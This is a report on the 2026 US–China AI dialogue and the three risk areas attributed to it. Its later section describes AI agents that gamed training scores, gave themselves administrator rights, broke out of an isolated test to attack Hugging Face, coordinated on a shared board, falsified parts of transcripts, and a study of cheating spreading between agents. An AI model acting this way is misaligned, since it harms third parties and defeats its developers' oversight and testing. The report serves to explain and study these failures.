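# The three risk areas reported for the 2026 US–China AI dialogue

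## What the Wall Street Journal reported in May 2026

On 6 May 2026, Lingling Wei of the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States and China were considering new official talks on artificial intelligence (AI). The two governments had held only one round before, in Geneva in May 2024. Her article, "U.S. and China Pursue Guardrails to Stop AI Rivalry From Spiraling Into Crisis", listed three risks that regular talks might address: AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. Neither government has published such a list.

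The article came out a week before President Donald Trump was due in Beijing to meet the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping. Its opening sentences, reprinted in OODA Loop's *U.S. and China Pursue Guardrails to Stop AI Rivalry*, cite "people familiar with the matter" as saying that both governments were weighing official discussions about AI and considering whether to put it on the summit's agenda. A line under the headline gave the motive as a shared recognition that "powerful AI models could trigger crises neither side is prepared to manage".

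Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was leading the American side, while Beijing had not yet designated his counterpart, according to the Reuters summary by Arámburo (2026), *US, China weigh launch of official discussions on AI, WSJ reports*. Digital Watch's *US and China reportedly weigh AI risk talks ahead of leaders' summit* reports that China's vice finance minister, Liao Min, had taken part in discussions about setting up the channel. It also reports that Liu Pengyu, spokesman for the Chinese embassy in Washington, said in reply that China was ready to communicate about reducing AI risks. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), drawing on Reuters, explains why finance officials were involved: the two countries' trade negotiators were coordinating AI matters because they already met often.

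Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Its sources may have been American, Chinese or both, and they may have wanted the talks to happen. Some details hint at a source in Washington, where the lead official was known and people were waiting for Beijing to name someone. Asked about the story, the Chinese foreign ministry said that the two sides were in communication about Trump's visit and that it had nothing specific to release. The Fudan researchers took this stock answer to imply that AI was a key item for both teams of diplomats, which seems a generous reading.

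The two presidents soon agreed to hold talks, which confirmed the core of the Journal's story, but the list of three risks still rests on what unnamed people told the newspaper. Later accounts of the risks cite the Journal or, more loosely, "U.S. media", so they add no independent evidence.

### The basic terms

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, able to help with homework, draft a contract and write software. One example is Claude Mythos, which the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but declined to release to the public. It had found previously unknown flaws in software. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, call the announcement the turning point for efforts to restart the dialogue.

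An AI agent is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human direction. A chatbot might suggest hotels for a holiday, while an agent can also compare prices, fill in the forms and pay. Unexpected behavior is an action that neither the developer nor the user asked for or foresaw, such as an agent canceling the flight home after the user tells it to make the trip cheaper. The user can still stop the agent and book another flight. Loss of control is the much more serious case in which people can no longer reliably correct or stop an AI system.

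People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, such as ChatGPT, so the developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse or close accounts. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, because its developer has published the weights, the numbers that the model learned in training. The developer can't withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. Leading American laboratories mostly keep their best models closed, while Chinese companies have made free downloads a centerpiece of their country's AI strategy, as the Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes. News reports usually call open-weight models "open-source", although in ordinary software that term means that the developer has published the code.

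Safeguards are the training and filters meant to make a model refuse harmful requests, such as a request to explain how to make nerve gas. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards that block sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology. MacCarthy and Schonander note that safeguards are harder to maintain on an open-weight model because users can modify their copy without the developer's knowledge or control.

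A non-state actor is a person or group not acting for a government, such as a terrorist cell, a gang that locks a hospital's computers for ransom, or an angry individual. AI may now give small groups without expertise abilities that only large states and sophisticated militaries used to have, according to Brookings, a research institute in Washington. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser to President Joe Biden, gives four examples in Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk*: cyberattacks that paralyze infrastructure, new biological weapons, disinformation campaigns and lethal drones. The Journal's three risks overlap, since a terrorist group's self-guiding drone is both an autonomous weapon and a tool of a non-state actor.

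Official talks are meetings between governments. Unofficial talks, which diplomats call "Track 2", bring together experts and former officials who can suggest ideas but cannot speak for their governments or sign agreements on their behalf. Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* that Tsinghua University in Beijing and Brookings have held 14 unofficial dialogues on AI and international security since October 2019, and that each side has published three studies of AI terminology. Jack Shanahan, a retired US Air Force general who took part in a different unofficial meeting in Thailand, told DefenseScoop (2024) that he wanted such exchanges to "help inform what we hope will be more and more official talks".

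The Journal's article described both the possible official talks and private exchanges between Craig Mundie, a former Microsoft research executive, and Chinese counterparts from Tsinghua and major AI companies. Participants said they had focused on the safety of frontier models, technical guardrails and strategic stability, meaning the conditions under which neither power feels pressure to strike first. Because these conversations were private, their topics are not evidence of what the governments meant to put on their own agenda.

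### How the wording changed in the retelling

Of the accounts that spell out the three risks, *AI Race May Be on the Docket for Trump's Meeting With Xi* (Mitchell, 2026), from 7 May, is the closest in time to the Journal's report. Mitchell reports that the two sides were considering "a recurring set of conversations" about risks "such as" the three. Other outlets changed the terms, including The Decoder in *The US and China are considering formal talks on AI* and, after the summit, The Wire China.

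| Account | Standing of the subjects | Military subject | Means of attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell | "considering" | "autonomous military systems" | "open-source tools" |
| Digital Watch | talks that "could focus on" them | "autonomous military applications" | "powerful open-source tools" |
| The Decoder | "planning regular meetings" | "autonomous weapons systems" | "open-source tools" |
| The Wire China | "scheduled for discussion at the summit" | "autonomous weapons" | "open-source tools" |
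| Fudan University | "under consideration", "narrowed to three specific risks" | "autonomous weapons systems" | "open-source frontier models" |

The Journal most probably referred to military systems and open-source tools. Mitchell and Digital Watch, the two accounts that attribute the list most carefully, both use "autonomous military" and differ only in the noun that follows. Four of the five accounts use "tools". This is an inference from paraphrases, so no argument should depend on a single word of the list. The wording still matters, because the broader terms would let the talks cover things that the narrower ones leave out.

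An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A drone that finds and attacks a tank on its own qualifies, but one that a soldier steers to the tank by video link does not. The term "autonomous military systems" would also include uncrewed ships that patrol without firing and software that plans the movement of supplies. Read loosely, it could even include decision-support software, which sorts through intelligence or recommends a course of action but leaves the decision to an officer.

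An incident from the spring of 2026 shows why that last category might concern both governments. Ruberry (2026) reports in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk* that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese vessel in the Middle East after an AI chatbot misidentified materials on board, and that a source told CNN the episode "almost started a war". If the account is right, the danger came from people acting on a wrong answer rather than from a weapon choosing a target, so an agenda confined to autonomous weapons would not have covered it. Strictly speaking, even the broader phrase fits the case badly, since a chatbot that answers an analyst's question is hardly autonomous.

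"Open-source tools" is also the broader term. It includes open-weight models, but also programs with no AI in them, such as free scanners that search a network for weak points and published collections of ready-made attack code. It also includes software that lets a model act as an agent by running commands on a computer. A criminal could connect free software of this kind to a closed model through an ordinary paid account. That attack could fall within talks about open-source tools, but not talks about open-source frontier models. The narrower wording would also be more awkward for Beijing because it would single out the kind of product that Chinese companies release.

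The Fudan version also changed the remaining subject from models behaving unexpectedly, as other accounts describe it, to "unexpected failures or loss of control of frontier models". The canceled flight is unexpected behavior but nothing like a loss of control, so the addition moves the emphasis from everyday faults toward catastrophe. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, cited by the Center for American Progress, has found many different definitions of "loss of control" in use in China, so not everyone would understand the added term the same way.

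Mitchell's "such as" and The Decoder's "risks like" present the three risks as examples, while Fudan's "narrowed to three" presents them as the complete list left after the governments had dropped other subjects. If the Journal's sources were only giving examples, the absence of biological weapons or lost jobs tells us little about what either government had ruled out.

### Considered, planned and agreed

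The retellings also presented possible talks as planned. On 6 May the Journal reported that the governments were "considering" talks and that the two presidents had yet to decide whether to put AI on the formal agenda. The Decoder's headline kept "considering", but its text said the two countries were planning regular meetings on the three risks. The Wire China warned that nobody had officially confirmed this, but wrote that three topics were scheduled for the summit itself. That merged two separate questions in the Journal's story, whether the presidents would discuss AI in Beijing and what officials might discuss in regular meetings afterwards.

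Some of the confusion predates the Journal's 6 May article. In late April, the Journal published a profile of Bessent while a delegation from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American research group, was in China to discuss loss of control. According to the institute's *Ahead of Beijing*, the profile described a standing effort in the administration to monitor AI risks, from runaway systems to catastrophic misuse, and confirmed that AI would be on the summit agenda. The 6 May article was more cautious about the agenda.

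Over the next two weeks, officials made the talks more definite but did not confirm the list of three risk areas. On 10 May, American officials told reporters that they expected Trump to raise AI guardrails with Xi (Axios, *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails*, 2026). On 14 May, during the summit, Bessent spoke in an interview of a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, 2026). He was speaking on the record about one of the three subjects, which he described as an American aim.

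On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the two presidents had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. In Xinhua's account, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), he spoke of development, governance and the common welfare but named no risks. An analysis of the announcement, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, found no details in it on scope or content. Domino Theory concluded that nothing was known except that a dialogue would take place.

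By May 2026, the governments had agreed to talk, but the three risks were still only topics that unnamed people said were under consideration. The first comparable public statement on military AI came in November, when Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

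## What the two governments have said the talks cover

By early December 2026, the public record included something corresponding to each of the three subjects in the Journal's report. Nearly all of the specific statements came from one official, Scott Bessent. The only texts both governments have issued, which date from late September, describe the talks as an exchange of views on "risks and benefits" and name no particular risk.

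### From the Beijing summit to July

Bessent's CNBC interview of 14 May was the first on-the-record statement about what the talks might cover. He discussed the protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models. Lawder reports that he also thought Beijing wanted to talk only because the United States was ahead, and that he spoke of putting "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into the effort and then rolling those out to the world.

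Chinese experts had a more equal arrangement in mind. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argued on the same day that China would not accept "being folded passively into" risk-assessment frameworks that Washington alone had defined, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. She does not speak for her government, but a Chinese official could easily raise the same objection.

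Treasury Secretary Bessent was thinking about Anthropic's Mythos, which officials feared criminals or terrorists would use to disrupt markets. The Treasury was helping the 11 largest American banks patch their systems, so it is not surprising that he started with non-state attackers.

On 17 May the White House published its fact sheet on the summit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). It covers Boeing aircraft, beef, rare earths, Iran, North Korea and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. Yet Bessent described the coming talks on "AI protocols" as one of the summit's three most important achievements. Perhaps the two presidents had agreed on too little to put in writing, or perhaps the White House preferred to publicize sales. The United States published no summit text against which the Journal's list could be checked.

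The Chinese foreign ministry also named no subjects when it confirmed the talks on 19 May. Among Chinese officials, Xie Feng, the ambassador in Washington, came closest to describing their scope. He said before the summit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off" and race to the top on safety, which could cover almost any precaution.

Bessent expected talks to begin within four to eight weeks, or by mid-July at the latest. On 21 July, Quartz (2026) relayed a Reuters report, based on five unnamed sources, that the governments were now planning to meet in September. They had not settled the attendees, location or agenda. One source said that Beijing would need another month of internal consultations to choose which ministries to send.

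The same report contained the clearest indication so far that China wanted technical engagement on AI rather than political talks. In a technical meeting, engineers and regulators might compare test methods or definitions, while in a political one, senior officials would bargain over commitments. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, had modest hopes for the first round and thought the two sides would try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

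### The first exchange, in New York

At the first exchange, on Sunday 20 September, Bessent and US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer met Vice Premier He Lifeng and trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters (Stanciuc, 2026, *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*). The bank had lent the room because security for the United Nations General Assembly was about to close off much of the area. Lower-level teams continued the talks on Monday. The four principals were all finance or trade officials, so they probably did not spend long on test methods or autonomous weapons.

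A few days before the meeting, Bessent said the United States was open to discussing shared AI risks (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). Stanciuc cites a more detailed report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that the American side intended to raise AI-directed cyberattacks and the misuse of agents, and to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats. This plan was closer to the Journal's third subject than to its first, because misuse of an agent is a different problem from an agent that misbehaves on its own.

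At the meeting, Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. He told reporters that he wanted "a shared vision of common goals and common threats" (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*), but he did not list the threats. Greer said the talks would exclude American export controls on AI chips and the equipment for making them. According to Stanciuc, Beijing has wanted to reopen those controls more consistently than any other issue.

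Chinese officials said much less. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. The state news agency Xinhua listed AI-related issues alongside trade and investment but did not mention the American proposal. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group called the notification mechanism an "initial outcome", although Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the idea.

On 24 September He Yadong, a spokesman for China's Commerce Ministry, said the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI. He placed it under their economic and trade consultation mechanism, the regular channel for tariff negotiations, which was then in its eighth round. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes him on tariffs and the new trade and investment councils, but he did not say what the AI dialogue covered. "First" can only mean the first under that mechanism, since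 officials from both countries had met in Geneva in 2024. Washington had kept chips out of the discussion, but holding the dialogue within trade talks could give China a natural place to bring them up again.

### The two fact sheets of late September

The White House released a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on Friday 25 September, the day Xi's state visit to Washington ended. The Chinese government published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the AI passages from both, which are nearly identical. Both governments announced a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits" and a bilateral communication channel for incidents.

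The American and Chinese texts differ in two details. The next exchange would occur "by November 2026" in the American text and "in November 2026" in the Chinese one. The American text also calls the technology "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for all AI, while the Chinese text calls it AI. The White House said that the two leaders had agreed to use the new name, but Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) and the Chinese foreign ministry's later remarks use only "AI".

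Neither passage defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had explained which events would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. An AI agent escaping its developer's control, a terrorist's cyberattack or a military accident might all count. The channel is therefore consistent with all three subjects the Journal reported, but it doesn't confirm that the talks cover any of them.

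The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). That item was separate from the AI channel, and CBS News does not connect it with autonomous systems.

Over the following days, officials added some details missing from the texts. Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI* (2026) reported on 28 September that Bessent said future discussions could address protocols for responding to critical threats, including AI agents that nobody can control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors. No official has come closer to the Journal's list. Bessent included two of its three subjects, left out military systems, and added biological weapons, which the Journal did not mention. He said only that the talks could cover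 these subjects, and no Chinese official repeated his list.

Asked about the dialogue that same Monday, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called it an "important pathway" toward AI that benefits everyone, and said China wanted the United Nations to have a central role in governing the technology. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had already rejected a similar idea. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as writing that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The two governments had agreed to talk but disagreed in public about what the talks should lead to.

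Even the channel was not yet settled. On 3 October, a week after both governments had announced it, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) still described it as an American proposal. Most likely the two governments had agreed in principle in September and left the working details to negotiate.

### What Trump and Xi have said about AI rules

The two presidents have spoken about AI rules in more general terms than Bessent, and they seem to disagree. On the morning of the White House summit, Trump said that super intelligence would be a big topic but that he wanted to leave it "exactly where it is". He said China wanted the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026), which quotes Bloomberg. Hours later, Xi urged safeguards and human control, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026).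 He told Trump that the two countries could continue their dialogue and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI".

Trump's claim about China had some basis, though. In September, several heads of American AI companies had called for stricter regulation, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who argued that it would require cooperation with China. ChinaTechNews reports that Trump dismissed the fears behind these calls as a "sick conspiracy" to help China in the AI race, while the Chinese leadership and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings fearmongering meant to help the United States. Trump has also said that slowing down would let China catch up.

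Xi's public remarks favor human control of AI and oppose its misuse, but he has not proposed a specific limit on what Chinese companies may build or release. In July, at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, he presented China as the leading advocate of open-source AI and criticized countries that put their own security above that of others. Quartz reports that listeners took the criticism as a reference to American chip controls.

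The word "guardrails" adds to the confusion. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, contrasts the continuing talks with Trump's public rejection of guardrails. The two are compatible if the word is being used in different senses. Bessent has used it to mean shared good practice against misuse, which places little burden on American companies, whereas Trump seems to take it to mean restrictions on development.

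### November: a speech, a summit and a missing round

Bessent gave his fullest account of the dialogue on 10 November, in a speech in New York to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a private organization that promotes US-Chinese contact. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which carries the Reuters report, also quotes him as expecting the countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". Bessent also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

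Pre-release testing is relevant to the first of the Journal's subjects, because tests can catch a model behaving in ways its developer never intended, and to the third, because tests can reveal whether a model would help someone attack a power grid. "Human judgment" might refer to weapons, but it could equally refer to an office worker checking what an AI agent has done.

Xie Feng spoke at the same dinner. He called for wider cooperation in trade, technology and culture and for careful handling of differences, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商"超级智能"* (2026), a report on 凤凰网, the website of the broadcaster Phoenix. The report attributes no proposal on AI risks to him.

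Trump and Xi met on 19 November in Shenzhen, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump told NBC that both men thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but that they had not gone into the definition. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports these remarks, but its publisher, BigGo Finance, is an aggregator whose quotations may have been translated into another language and back, so the exact words are uncertain. The headline also sounds firmer than the interview, in which Trump described a shared opinion. On the same day, he said that he opposed strong regulation of super intelligence and would not allow it.

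The Chinese account of the meeting, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against the security risks of AI, so that it "always remains under human control". Trump asked for more cooperation on farm products, energy and super intelligence. The two sides also agreed to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole. The account does not mention guardrails or specify whether the plan will cover AI.

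The understanding on military decisions that Bessent described on 20 November might be one of Trump's minimum guardrails. The Xinhua text does not mention it. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that, more than a week later, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

There is no public record that the round of talks due in November took place, or of who attended and what they discussed. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) still described it as upcoming. Officials may have counted their conversations in Shenzhen as the November round. Bessent had said that the summit would advance the dialogue, and Phoenix reported that he planned to make super intelligence a main topic with the Chinese side during the APEC meetings. Or the round may have been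 delayed, as the first one was in the summer. I lean toward the first explanation, but only slightly, because Bessent returned from Shenzhen talking about what the presidents had agreed and not about a meeting of officials.

The presidents' next meeting, their fourth of the year, is due in mid-December at the G20 summit of major economies in Miami. Lawder and Chiacu report two trade items for it: final tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side, and the future of the tariff truce. Neither government has announced an AI item. According to Stan, the United States, which hosts the summit, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on AI in Miami would probably come from the presidents' own conversation.

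### The reported list against the public record

The table sets each of the Journal's subjects beside the closest official statements.

| Reported subject | Closest official statement | Government | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models that behave unexpectedly | Talks could cover AI agents that nobody can control | United States | Reported 28 September |
| | The countries expect to exchange methods for testing models before release | United States | 10 November |
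| | AI should always remain under human control | China | 19 November |
| Autonomous military systems | The presidents agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions | United States | 20 November |
| Attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools | A protocol should keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models | United States | 14 May |
| | The countries should guard against misuse or malicious use of AI | China | 24 September |
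| | Talks could cover the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state actors | United States | Reported 28 September |
| No particular subject | A dialogue on risks and benefits, and a channel for incidents | Both | 25–26 September |

The two governments are fairly close on the first subject, but both have moved toward the extreme case, which is loss of control. Bessent has talked about uncontrollable agents and Xi about human control. Neither man has mentioned the more ordinary faults that "behave unexpectedly" would also include.

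Only the US government has mentioned military decisions. Bessent presented the understanding as mutual, and Xi's general phrase about human control is compatible with it, but the Chinese text gives no indication that weapons came up.

The match is weakest on the third subject. Xi's phrase "misuse or malicious use" could refer to governments as easily as to gangs. None of these statements mentions open-source tools. In May, Bessent was worried about Mythos, a closed model, and keeping criminals away from it would do nothing about open-weight models. In his November interview, he complained that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models, but he gave this as a reason for American laboratories to stay ahead, not as a subject for the talks.

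## How AI models come to behave unexpectedly

Much of the unexpected behavior that AI companies reported in 2026 arose because a model had learned during training to pursue a score that poorly measured what its developer wanted. This cause is more ordinary than Bessent's and Xi's remarks about control might suggest.

### From a training score to an unwanted action

Developers first train a frontier model to predict text, which gives it broad knowledge. They then have it practice a huge number of tasks, in a stage called reinforcement learning. A scoring program grades each attempt, and training makes the steps that led to high scores more likely in future.

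The score only approximates the developer's goal. Suppose a company trains an agent to book holidays. No program can measure whether the traveler will enjoy the trip, so the scoring program checks that a booking exists and that the total is within budget. An agent that leaves out the flight home passes both checks, and training then makes it more likely to leave out flights. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a good score in a way its developer did not intend.

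OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, found cases of AI models being rewarded for cheating when it searched its training records in the summer of 2026. In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent used a weakness in the test setup to reach the original and copy it. The scoring program rewarded the perfect match, so training reinforced the cheating.

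An agent that has learned to cheat can change things on a computer, while a chatbot can only write a bad answer. Another OpenAI agent had to publish a post showing a particular time on a practice social media site. The site had no setting for the time, so the agent explored its computer, gave itself full administrator rights and used them to change the time, which also earned a reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common over one of the training runs behind the model that later led the Hugging Face attack.

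Tasks with no honest solution are especially risky. On 8 May 2026, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent in training an impossible task, which was to fill in a spreadsheet from files stored online without internet access. After working for a long time, the agent tried and failed to get online by breaking into an internal store of software packages. A person would probably have reported the missing files. OpenAI trains its models to persist because useful work can take hours, but a persistent model may try forbidden methods when no permitted ones are left.

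Developers can't easily remove either cause. OpenAI says its training runs are too large for it to ensure that every task works as intended. It also points out that an efficient shortcut is often what a user wants, which makes it hard to distinguish cleverness from cheating.

### Malfunction, cheating, exceeding limits and loss of control

In a plain malfunction, a model makes a mistake while doing its assigned job. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI, quotes OpenAI's description of a case at Irregular, a company that tests OpenAI's models. Irregular had set up a practice attack on a fictional target whose name happened to match a real web address. The test was connected to the internet by mistake, and the model broke into the real website as if it were part of the exercise. The chatbot that misidentified materials on a Chinese vessel also malfunctioned, if the account of that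 episode is right.

Cheating means getting the score without doing the task, as in the copied software case. By itself, cheating spoils a test result but harms nobody outside the laboratory. A model exceeds its authorized limits when it uses access it was not given, like the agent that made itself an administrator to change the time on a post.

Even an agent that breaks every rule is under control if it stops when its operator switches it off. Better scoring would reduce cheating, and tighter permissions would make it harder for agents to exceed their limits. But people can't count on fixing a loss of control after it happens, so they have to prevent it.

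### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into its systems during a test that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet.

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well models can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, an agent must break into a program through a specific flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most the models could do. Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public with its usual safeguards. The other, an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents, did most of the damage.

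The first warnings had come in May, when agents in training began leaving one another notes in the internal software store. One agent that needed a file wrote "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Later that month, agents used the store to reach the internet, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm about the ExploitGym agents, but the staff on call advised that the test could continue. The agents' traffic knocked the store offline on 4 July. The next day, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator access to it. Staff fixed the weaknesses they knew about, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

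On 8 July agents reached the internet again through a different, previously unknown flaw. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face using login details accidentally left exposed online and flaws in the company's own systems. They ran code on 41 of the server workers that process its datasets, downloaded four private collections of code and read some private data. They also used accounts on four other services, according to OpenAI. The Decoder puts the total at about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days.

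Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. Its security software, which uses AI to sort through alerts, flagged the activity. The company closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced its credentials and informed law enforcement. It found no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets on its site. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the break-in to an autonomous system of AI agents but said the company could not identify the model behind it.

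OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer, to find out whether the intruder had taken any OpenAI data. On 19 July, OpenAI's own monitoring tool flagged agents attacking its research systems. On 20 July, its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies concluded that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made this public on 21 July.

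Hugging Face used a Chinese model to reconstruct the attack, which meant analyzing more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried closed models, but their safeguards blocked the requests because the records were full of attack commands. It then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers, and did in hours what would usually take days. Roytburg reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, later told the United Nations Security Council that his team had fought the attack with a Chinese open model. The company's original account gives GLM a slightly smaller role, showing what the attacker had done and which credentials it had touched rather than stopping the attack.

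In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident" and described the models as "hyperfocused" on finding a solution to the test. The statement also quoted Delangue's response that "AI safety won't be solved by any single company working in secret". OpenAI's later technical report called the episode an outlier that arose from impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The ExploitGym tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on their improvised message board.

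OpenAI also let three outside researchers examine the agents' records. They came from METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI under control. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and unethical, but they took part anyway to help the other agents on the board.

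The inquiry also found that hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's scoring program worked, and not, as OpenAI first said, to get the solutions. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers. They assumed the program would check whether they had earned each answer honestly, but it made no such check.

The inquiry was limited in that the three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. They also found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 percent of those transcripts. OpenAI says that no such attempt it observed affected the logs used by its graders and monitors, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' finding unless the two refer to different records.

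The incident fell short of a loss of control, but not by much. For 12 days OpenAI could not correct its agents because it did not know what they were doing outside its network. Once its staff understood, they could still stop the test. They removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and on 25 July stopped all use of the research model. According to OpenAI's later account of its Astra models, the company also paused some frontier training for two weeks and did not restart one large run until 28 August.

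### How cheating spreads from one agent to another

More than 90 percent of the agents active on the message board during the main phase of the attack quickly joined in. Research from November suggests why. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether agents cheat more after seeing another agent cheat. The study included 17 experiments with six frontier models and 20,111 agents, each usually one session of a model working on one problem. Vaid registered each experiment's design and predictions in advance, which makes it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

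Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, so a correct program would fail it. The instructions forbade any special trick to pass the tests and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the faulty test, while a dishonest one could write code that recognized the faulty test and returned the wrong answer needed to pass it.

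Seven percent of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then gave teams of agents a shared record of their teammates' code, which showed whether an automatic check had accepted or rejected each piece. The table compares agents that had seen cheating with those that had not.

| What the agents had seen | Share that cheated | Share in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| A teammate's accepted cheat in the shared record | 94% | 4% |
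| A cheating neighbor in a network of 256 agents | 44% | 2% |
| An accepted cheat on an earlier problem, in the same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| Only notes from an agent that had seen an accepted cheat | 39% | 32% |

Rejecting cheats did not reliably stop them from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings from honest agents helped more when they came early. After a warning, 20 percent of agents copied a cheat that had no label, while 82 percent copied one marked as accepted in the record.

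Even without a teammate, 30 of 68 agents cheated when told that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Vaid favors the explanation that the agents treat acceptance as permission. They may also, or instead, be learning a working method from the record, which would explain why many copied rejected cheats too.

Vaid concludes that cheating carries over to new tasks, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that cheating spreads. The effect largely disappeared when a new agent took over with only written notes. In the large networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on a second problem. The bad example seems to influence an agent most while the agent can still see it.

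The models also differed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. But Vaid tested no other Anthropic model, and cites a study in which an earlier Claude copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

A laboratory study like this can show cause and effect, because the researcher changes one thing and keeps the model and the rule the same, but not how often agents cheat in ordinary use. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, every task was a programming problem that agents could not pass without cheating, and about four-fifths of the sessions used a single OpenAI model.

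Deployed agents also work under extra instructions and checks. OpenAI reports that in early experiments, its standard product setup cut attacks on forbidden systems during ExploitGym to less than 1 percent of their previous rate. However, OpenAI was testing its own product, and in July it was testing research models without this setup. Like Vaid's experiments, the Hugging Face incident involved impossible tasks and a shared record of other agents' work. It supports the idea that cheating can spread outside a laboratory study, but one incident is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

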